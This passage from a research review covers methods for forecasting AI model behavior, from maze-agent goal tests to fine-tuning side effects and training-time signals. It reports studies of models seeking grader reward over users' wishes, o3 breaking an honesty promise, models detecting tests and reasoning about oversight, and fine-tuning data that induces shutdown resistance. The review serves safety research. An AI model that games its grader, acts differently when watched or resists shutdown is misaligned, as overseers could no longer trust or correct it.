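Under the equations with the fitted numbers, training on a red cross raises its value from −1.38 to 1.43. The value of a green cross rises from −1.06 to 0.83, but the value of a red ring rises only from −2.03 to −1.34, because the fitted S makes the cross shape much easier to learn than the color red. If the trained agent then meets a green cross and a red ring, the forecast is a 65% chance that it reaches the cross first, a 7% chance that it reaches the ring first, and a 28% chance that it reaches neither.

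The equations also imply that an earlier goal can block a later one. If the agent already values red, the value of a red cross starts closer to 1/τ, so training on it adds less value to the cross shape. Brown and Young saw this effect in real agents. An agent trained on a red diamond before the red cross ended up valuing crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

The full method identified the favored object 87.71% of the time, but the agents in this test had also supplied the data used to fit the 57 numbers. The transfer tests are more informative. Brown and Young scored them by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones.

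| Fitted on | Tested on | Full method | Last training stage only | Equal odds for every outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of training plans | The other 25% | 0.153 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| One-stage plans | Two-stage plans | 0.185 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| Plans without distractor objects | Plans with them | 0.154 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The method's error was roughly half that of a forecast of equal odds, even for kinds of training plan that were not in its own training data. Forecasts based only on the most recent goal were clearly worse, so an agent's earlier training matters. The order of the stages mattered less, and a version of the method that left out stage order scored 0.202 on two-stage plans.

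The latent variables describe the agents' behavior. Brown and Young fitted these 57 numbers to what the agents did, without using the 4.8 million weights of any network. A high value for "cross" means that the agent tends to go to crosses. It doesn't show whether any part of the network represents crosses, or would still do so in a different maze. The method therefore belongs to the behavioral baseline, and an internal method that predicts goals only equally well has shown no uplift, even if it seems to explain more.

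It is unclear how widely the method applies. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, which suits a world that the experimenters built out of colors and shapes. To use it on a language model, someone would first have to decide which features to list.

### Tests that separate rival goals

Putting two objects in a maze is enough to show which one an agent prefers. A similar test is harder to devise for a language model that may have learned to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. Such a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as one that follows its users' wishes, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

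Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones, and the other copy learns the reverse. The documents describe only these preferences and never how an AI responds to them, so that the model has no behavior to imitate. If R is the share of programs with mostly double quotation marks, the measure is

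Δ = logit R(grader prefers double, users single) − logit R(grader prefers single, users double),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers first tried teaching one preference at a time, which failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Setting two authorities against each other removes the ambiguity about whom the model is trying to please. On short programming tasks, the improved test correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

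The team then tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that left out safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish it only by breaking that promise. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2 in log-odds. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the average preference for the grader also rose during training.

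This is a behavioral test, since nobody reads the model's activations. Unlike an ordinary one, it requires permission to fine-tune the model and the assumption that the fine-tuned copies still resemble the original. In the promise task, both sets of documents made the earlier copy of o3 more honest, possibly because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies allows for such an effect, but neither copy's rate is a forecast for the original model.

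The trend may also be specific to certain training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, did not replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. One small project on another model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model will become more reward-seeking as training continues.

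### Which traits will training favor?

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because tracking the grader works in many different tasks. Several recent papers try to turn such arguments into mathematics. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, when offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the equation is

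change in the average trait = Cov(fitness, trait)/average fitness.

Reward takes the place of fitness. If half of a model's answers mention the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.4, the covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1, so one round of selection raises the share of answers that mention the grader from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if mentioning the grader has no effect on reward, because the trait can spread by "hitchhiking" on whatever made those answers better. Real training adjusts shared weights rather than copying whole answers, so the example shows only the direction of the pressure.

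Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements would let researchers compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments made so far about these pressures. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to explore when training favors reward-seeking, and proposes that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

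Unlike persistence, these theories give a forecaster a reason to expect a change before it shows up in the record. They also suggest measuring during training whether answers with a worrying trait earn more reward than answers without it. But predicting that a trait will become more common is still far from forecasting how often a particular model will show it.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

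Some failures are so rare that a test of practical size will probably miss them. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the riskier conversations and correcting for the bias this introduces.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums. For each test query they estimate p, the probability that it produces the behavior. This can be above zero even if the behavior never appears in a sample of replies. They rescale it as ψ = −ln(−ln p) and study the highest scores. Toward the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ falls along a roughly straight line. If its slope is −a, the highest score to expect among n queries is

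ψ_max(n) ≈ (ln n + b)/a,

where b is a constant.

Suppose that a = 2 and that the most dangerous of 1,000 test queries has p = e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Among 100,000 queries, ψ_max is higher by ln(100)/2, which divides −ln p by 10, so the most dangerous query has p = e^(−1), or 37%. A model can thus look safe in a small test and still fail soon after release, without having changed. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could hold for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method works only if the line continues beyond the data and users send the same mix of queries as the testers did.

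### Where behavior alone runs out

That second condition fails if something absent from the tests triggers the behavior. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times in their audit of some 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they would very probably catch any kind that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. But the figure applies only to the kinds of conversation in the sample. If a model misbehaves only when it has a tool that did not exist when users wrote those messages, sampling more of them will not reveal the misbehavior. The altered coin network in the previous section is an extreme case, because the term that turns it away from the coin is exactly zero on every training input.

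Models can also recognize tests. Williams and colleagues showed a copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of another copy's work and asked whether each came from a test. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. It seems to have recognized most of the tests from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. Højmark and colleagues found that telling a model what its grader prefers can backfire because the model may recognize the test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the stated conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

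Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem, with rates of test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. But it only works for situations that have already come up. To learn what a model would do with a new kind of power or opportunity, researchers have to invent the situation, and the model may notice that it is being tested.

Chance differences between training runs cause a different kind of failure. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) revisited a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, whose agent had learned to reach a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent had made lines vanish about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They corrected this in a simpler maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in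 their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels.

Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many agents chose it over the gem while others still chose the gem, and most remained good at solving mazes. The agents probably differed because digital images store yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either color channel, and training gives it no reason to favor one. Agents that chose the green line over the yellow gem were therefore often responding to the line's green color rather than its shape.

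Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Just one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Anyone who had tested a few dozen agents would probably not have found one like it.

A forecast from the training plan can give only the proportions of such agents, because the plan is the same for all of them. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single seed, so some of their method's remaining error may be due to chance, which no forecast from the plan could remove. Testing the individual agent helps. In a version of the maze with a black background, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent that did not fit the pattern preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow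 gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could only guess at how it recognized its goal. In such a case, a forecaster might learn something by looking inside the network that is not in the behavioral record.

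## Forecasting what fine-tuning will do before training starts

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the weights, so a mechanism in the current model may not be there afterward. Internal evidence could still help if the model's activations on the new examples show which way training will push it. Without such evidence, the forecaster has to judge from the text of the examples, the model's current behavior, and the results of fine-tuning other models.

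### How narrow data can have broad effects

The best-known failure of this kind is emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialized for programming. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not have this effect, so the flaws in the code alone cannot explain it.

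The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code caused emergent misalignment only in versions specialized for programming. The format of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice without changing the content, and misalignment fell in every case, by 52.5% on average. Results can also differ greatly between two samples from the same harmful dataset. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports misalignment rates of up to 60% after training on one selected 5% of the data, and only 20% after training on another 5%.

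The outcome to be forecast is hard to define and measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behavior that fine-tuning causes on prompts outside the training domain. The harmful content must also lie outside that domain, and the change must not simply be a loss of ability. Measured rates still depend on which model judges the answers and where researchers set the thresholds. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length explained most of the almost immediate improvement that misaligned models appeared to show after a few well-behaved examples.

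People are not good at predicting the side effects of fine-tuning from the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find 6,575 datasets of ordinary-looking examples that each induce at least one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the nineteenth century. They showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which behavior each would induce. Many datasets induced several behaviors, and any of these counted as correct, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%.

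The 86% needs careful interpretation because when GPT-5.6 Sol did not name the behavior that the search had aimed for, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading any examples, would have done slightly better than the researchers. But the model did use information in the examples, since it named the intended behavior in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% expected by chance.

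Ye and colleagues found their datasets by fine-tuning one small model, and 72% of them also worked on all five other models they tried. This favors forecasting from the data alone, since the effect often does not depend on the model. But the share was 84% for datasets whose effects language-model auditors had predicted correctly, and 53% for those that every auditor got wrong. The datasets that are hardest to forecast from text therefore also have the effects that vary most between models. Activations might improve the forecasts in these cases, although some of the effects may be unreliable, since some datasets did not reproduce their effect even when the researchers repeated the training on the same model.

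### Measuring a trait in the training data

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that goes with a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, and compare its activations in the two conditions. The vector is the difference between the two averages,

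v = mean activation when showing the trait − mean activation when suppressing it.

According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process can run automatically from a description of the trait in words.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, *Persona Vectors* compares the training answers with the answers that the model would have given anyway. Let x_i be a training prompt, y_i the answer in the dataset, y_i′ the untrained model's own answer, and a(x, y) the average activation over an answer. The projection difference is

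ΔP = (1/n) Σ_i [a(x_i, y_i) − a(x_i, y_i′)]·v/|v|.

Suppose the training answers score 3.0 on average along the sycophancy direction. If the model's own answers to the same prompts average 1.0, the difference, ΔP, is 2.0 and training on the data should make the model more sycophantic. If its own answers already average 3.0, ΔP is zero and training should leave its sycophancy unchanged. The subtraction also removes whatever the prompts contribute to the scores. However, the forecaster must have the model generate an answer to every training prompt they use.

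In *Persona Vectors*, ΔP correlated strongly with how much of the trait models showed after fine-tuning. This is a real forecast because it uses only the training data and the model before fine-tuning. But an openly sycophantic dataset has a high ΔP and also looks sycophantic to anyone who reads it. Showing that ΔP helps would require it to improve on the forecasts of a capable reader who has seen the same examples.

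Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a direction found by prompting will always capture what training does. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, evil answers were concentrated on questions that resembled the training data. When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, that pattern was absent on average and varied widely between models. They also extracted misalignment directions from fine-tuned copies of the same model. The direction from an insecure-code copy was nearly unrelated to the one from a copy trained on bad medical advice. Removing it from the medical copy raised the misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the medical copy's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. These were not persona vectors, so the experiment does not test ΔP directly, but it suggests that no single direction will work for every dataset. (OpenAI's "toxic persona"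 feature is a related signal, but its discoverers found it by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.)

### Adding the data's average activation to the model

The method of Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, does not require the forecaster to define a trait direction. Manipulating Data Features, as they call it, runs the untrained model on the training examples and averages the activations at the final token (word or word fragment) of each. If h_i is the activation for example i at a given layer, the average is

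h = (1/n) Σ_i h_i.

The forecaster then asks the untrained model some test questions while adding a multiple of h to its activations a at every layer,

a_new = a + c·h,

and counts how often the behavior appears. The hope is that this push imitates the effect of training.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that never mention it. For example, a model told to love pandas continues lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists comes to prefer pandas. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite, in percent.

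| Favorite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for the panda and the UK are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but is much too low at 22%, since the model named Reagan almost every time. The New York forecast has the wrong direction. The average error over the four cases is 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for persistence. Four cases are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

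The choice of c makes the results look better than a true forecast would. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, aiming for the strongest expression of the trait that still left the model coherent. Because the model is unchanged at c = 0, choosing c this way will almost never forecast a decrease. It also leaves little room to forecast a large increase. In separate trials for Reagan, the forecast never rose above 21.4%, and by c = 3 the rate was falling as the model's output broke down.

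The fall in the New York rate is less puzzling given that fine-tuning on a comparison dataset without the hidden preference also cut it, to 0.8%. Most of the fall therefore had nothing to do with New York bias in the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar instability in preferences for animals. They drifted even during training on neutral data, and those that started higher fluctuated more, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two kinds of data. The New York forecast could be defended as an estimate of what the bias adds, since the biased data left the rate 2.6 points higher than the neutral data did, but a developer needs to know what the model will say after training.

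The two text-based baselines in this experiment, a keyword search and a GPT-4o rating of the examples for hidden signals, scored zero throughout. Wang and colleagues had already screened the data by keyword and by meaning to remove anything related to the favorites, so the baselines were repeating checks that the data had been filtered to pass. Neither baseline predicted a rate, although a language model could have done so if given the starting rates and the results of earlier subliminal-learning experiments.

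The researchers also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 adversarial prompts after training on four other datasets. The average error was 4.0 points, against 4.2 for persistence. With one of these datasets, harmless instructions that touched on safety, subtracting the data's average activation raised the unsafe rate to 48.00%, about as much as adding it did (47.25%). Because both raised the rate, this result is poor evidence that the average activation shows the direction in which training will change the model. However, the method used only about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, and it needed only four examples to forecast a rise in the preference for Reagan.

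### Forecasting which questions will draw bad answers

Activations may be better at showing where misbehavior will appear than how much of it there will be. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 user questions lay from the training data inside the untrained model, using

distance = 1 − cos(activation on the question, average activation on the training prompts).

After fine-tuning, models gave more evil answers to nearby questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73. It was −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the pattern came from the training.

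That correlation overstates how well one could forecast behavior on a single question. It uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. Li and colleagues also found that for three of their four datasets, the nearby questions tended to be more open-ended, which a reader can see without activations. They did not compare the method with a text-only similarity measure. When they added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the misalignment of the answers changed considerably, but distance no longer predicted the change. A direction they fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers predicted better, but a forecaster would not have those answers before training.

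*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of internal and behavioral prediction. Zhang and colleagues recorded activations on each test question before the narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation between held-out questions. The pretrained model's own scores on the same questions had a correlation of about 0.3 with the later scores, which means they explained about 9% of the variation. This difference doesn't establish an advantage for internal evidence, because the activation method used 150 variables fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, whereas the behavioral comparison used only the earlier score. A fairer comparison would test the activations against a model fitted to predict the same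 scores from the questions' text.

Some of this predictive power may also have little to do with the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the weights from before fine-tuning to estimate how the first step of fine-tuning would move a model on various groups of prompts. The estimates predicted the later movement, but the estimate for one dataset predicted the effects of another nearly as well. It mostly identified prompts on which the model was easy to move, whatever the data taught. That could help a developer choose test questions, but not determine which of two datasets is safer.

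### Forecasting from the data and the record of other models

The largest test of forecasts that use no activations is AlignmentForecastBench, introduced in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Each question asks whether fine-tuning one of the models on one of the datasets will increase one of the failures.

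To find the answers, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode, each with one misaligned option, and had the models answer every question 20 times before and after fine-tuning. A case counts as a "yes" only if it passes two tests. The misaligned option must become significantly more popular, by a paired test across the 200 questions (p < 0.05). The average increase must also exceed

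τ = μ + K·σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the same model trains on six harmless sets of factual questions. Chen and colleagues chose K for each model to keep false alarms on such data to 5% or less. If harmless training raises sycophancy by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and K is 2, an increase of less than 1.5 points doesn't count. This guards against the kind of drift that lowered the preference for New York.

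The test questions concern the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which appear in the forecaster's training cases. The forecaster therefore has to extrapolate to stronger models and new data at the same time. The answer was "yes" in 22% of the 426 test cases.

The best forecaster combines four signals:

- R, the failure mode's base rate, is how often that failure emerged in the training cases.
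- C, coherence, is how consistently the dataset pushes toward that failure. One language model investigates the data and writes a short report, and another scores it.
- B, breadth, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode.
- M is how often the model picks the misaligned options before fine-tuning.

After rescaling each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression,

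ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96R + 2.40B − 0.50C − 0.19M.

If all four signals are average, the forecast is 12%. If breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation above average, it is 48%, and if the failure is also one standard deviation more common than average, it is 71%. B is the largest of a dataset's C scores, so the two are almost interchangeable (they correlate at 0.97). The minus sign on C therefore does not mean that coherent data are safer, and leaving C out does not make the forecasts worse.

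| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Learned combination of the four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the four signals in its prompt | 0.785 |
| Frontier models, shown results from weaker models on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Inkling, an open model fine-tuned on the benchmark's answers | 0.682 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| The target model, forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 |

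The regression that combined the signals had a Brier score of 0.134, whereas predicting the test set's 22% rate for every case would score about 0.173. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well when given the same signals, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.206. Part of this gap may arise because the prompted models read a description of the rule for a "yes" but never saw its thresholds, while the regression had learned from thousands of labeled cases. The target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so their poor self-forecasts may reflect worse forecasting in general rather than a lack of insight into themselves.

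Much of the accuracy comes from knowing which failures are common. The base rate alone reaches an AUROC of 0.713. Adding the model's starting behavior raises this to 0.736, and reading the dataset adds roughly another 0.07. Chen and colleagues' prompted models did worse than the base rate alone, so an internal method should have to beat a forecaster that knows the base rates. The AUROC also depends on the choice of test cases, ranging from 0.71 to 0.90 over 200 random divisions of the models and datasets.

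### What the multiple-choice labels leave out

Choosing a misaligned answer from four options is different from producing one in conversation. Chen and colleagues call their questions a proxy, and one of their experiments shows the difference. They used the forecaster's signals to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, training on the filtered data added less misalignment than training on all of it. They also had an automated auditor hold long conversations with GPT-4.1 after each kind of training. GPT-4.1's score for misaligned behavior rose by 0.09 with filtering and 0.13 without, and the error bars overlapped.

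The "yes" label also covers very small changes. Excluding the harmless datasets, 15% of "yes" cases involved an increase of less than one percentage point. Removing such cases or raising the threshold left the AUROC between 0.79 and 0.83, so the main result does not depend on them. But a forecast of "yes" does not mean that users would notice a difference.

Several of the test datasets contain sycophantic answers, and sycophancy is one of the 16 failure modes. On some questions, then, a forecaster gets credit for predicting that training on flattery produces flattery, which is not emergent misalignment in the strict sense. In Ye and colleagues' collection, though, the search favored data whose effects readers would not expect. The benchmark also covers only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), with 1,000 examples per dataset. It does not cover reinforcement learning, where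 Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking grow.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies tested an activation-based forecaster and a strong data-based forecaster on the same forecasting questions, and a limited search found no other study that did. Comparing scores across the studies doesn't show which kind of forecaster is better, because the scores measure different things. The −0.73 from Li and colleagues is for predicting which questions draw evil answers from one model, while the 0.801 from Chen and colleagues is for predicting which combinations of model, data and failure mode go wrong.

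Chen and colleagues say they left activations out because Manipulating Data Features needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the proprietary models that, they write, make up much of the test set. But four of the five test models have public weights, and only GPT-4.1 is closed, so the comparison was possible for most of them. The closest substitute they offer is M, the model's rate of misaligned answers before training, which has an AUROC of 0.410 on its own. M has the same value whatever the dataset, whereas Manipulating Data Features and ΔP both measure how a particular model responds to particular data.

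The four signals lack that kind of information. In the benchmark's training cases, the failure mode, the dataset and the model, added one after another, accounted for 60% of the variation in outcomes. The other 40% came from models reacting differently to the same data, or from noise in the labels. Activations on the training examples could in principle explain some of this remainder. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), for example, already uses activations, with sparse autoencoders, to guess what preference data will teach. For the models with public weights, adding ΔP to the regression as a fifth signal would show how much it improves a forecast that already uses the text and the base rates.

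## Internal warning signs during training

During fine-tuning, a forecaster can observe how the weights change instead of guessing. Developers save copies of the network as it trains, known as checkpoints, and can examine the activations and weights of each one. If some internal measure reliably changed before the network's behavior did, they could stop the run or change the data in time. They would have to choose the measure before the run, because among thousands of internal quantities, a few will always change early by chance. The measure would also have to stay stable in runs that end well.

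### A network that memorizes before it generalizes

The best-understood case is a very small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

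By studying the finished network, Nanda and colleagues found that it treats addition as rotation around a circle.

1. It converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, for a few whole numbers k.
2. It combines the two inputs with identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It scores every possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the different values of k. Each term is largest when c is correct.

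The main network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not be enough. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, close to the correct answer's 1, but with k = 35 it scores −0.990. If all five frequencies counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 about 1.4. Removing any one of the five from the network's outputs greatly increased its loss (prediction error), while removing all the other frequencies cut the loss by 70%.

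This let the researchers define two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its outputs keep only the five key frequencies and a constant. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when only those five frequencies are removed from its outputs. A memorized solution is spread over many frequencies, so removing five barely hurts its performance. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network relies more on the algorithm.

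| Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

Excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the network's test performance improved. But it could not have served as a forecast, because Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network. They also say they could not have predicted when test performance would jump. The timing depended heavily on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, and the network never generalized without this or a similar penalty.

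Both measures use only the network's output scores, so anyone who knew the five frequencies could have calculated the measures without looking inside the network, but it was studying the internals that showed which frequencies to use. That knowledge does not carry over easily even to other arithmetic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes two related Fourier measures and finds that one works well for addition and the other for multiplication.

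### How tightly the data pin down the weights

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, does not require knowing the algorithm in advance. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Let w* be a setting that minimizes the loss, at least locally, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks,

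V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m usually matters little. The exponent λ is the LLC. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the weights to that tolerance takes λ more bits.

If the loss is w², the acceptable settings lie between −√ε and √ε, and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is wider for small ε, and λ = 1/4. With d weights that each matter separately, as in w1² + … + wd², λ = d/2. A low LLC means the weights can change in many ways with almost no effect on the loss, a property called degeneracy.

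On ordinary levels, where coin = wall, the small coin network from earlier has a squared error of (w1 + w2 − 1)². The settings with low error form a narrow strip along the line w1 + w2 = 1, so the LLC, λ, is 1/2, although a network with two weights could have an LLC of 1. The low value suggests that the data don't fully determine the weights. But the coin network and the wall network lie on the same line and have the same LLC, so the LLC can't help predict whether the agent will go to the coin or the wall.

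Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space of millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the estimate

λ̂ = nβ·[average L(w) near w* − L(w*)],

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss on them, and β sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. The nearby weights come from gradient descent with added noise, while a penalty of (γ/2)·|w − w*|² pulls them back toward w*. If low-loss settings are plentiful, the average loss barely rises and the estimate is low.

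The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a mid-training checkpoint is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates when the pull toward w* was strong enough. But γ and the other sampling settings need tuning, and *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls measuring the LLC "extremely non-trivial". Estimates can rarely be checked against exact values, because deriving those values generally takes mathematics specific to each model, as *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

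### Stages of learning

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) while training a language model with about 3 million weights. They used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide training into five stages, and could recognize changes in the model that coincided with four of them. The model first learned which word fragments tend to follow each other, then common longer sequences. In the next two stages it built an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that lets a model continue a phrase it has seen earlier in the text. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage. A developer who treated every new stage in the LLC curve as a warning would sometimes investigate and find nothing.

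A more specific measure did give an early sign. The heads that would later form the induction circuit started to share information during the second stage, before the researchers could measure any change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. As with the Fourier measures, the researchers chose this signal in hindsight, because they knew which heads to examine from having seen the circuit form.

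A second network, trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input, is closer to the problem of goal misgeneralization. Between 40,000 and 320,000 training steps, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on sequences with unusually large numbers. Its ordinary test score did not reveal this decline, but the LLC, an internal measure, fell sharply over the same period. The fall in the LLC would not have identified large numbers as the inputs to test, however, and a behavioral test that included them would have exposed the problem.

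The direction of the change is also an unreliable guide. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks that learn modular addition and describes grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a higher LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. Estimates made from the training data alone tracked the start of generalization. The LLC therefore fell as these networks improved, but it also fell in the network that became worse with large numbers.

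In reinforcement learning, the LLC can rise as an agent improves. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Then it learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. The LLC rose sharply at each transition, while regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, fell.

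The middle stage resembles the CoinRun agent's habit of running to where the coin used to be. But the LLC rose as regret fell, so it showed nothing in advance that the reward did not already show. A developer also could not have told from the LLC's plateau alone whether the agent was seeking the corner or the cheese.

### Choosing between solutions that fit equally well

When two solutions have the same training loss, the theory does say which one a Bayesian learner should favor. For n training examples, each solution has a free energy of approximately

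F = nL + λ·log n,

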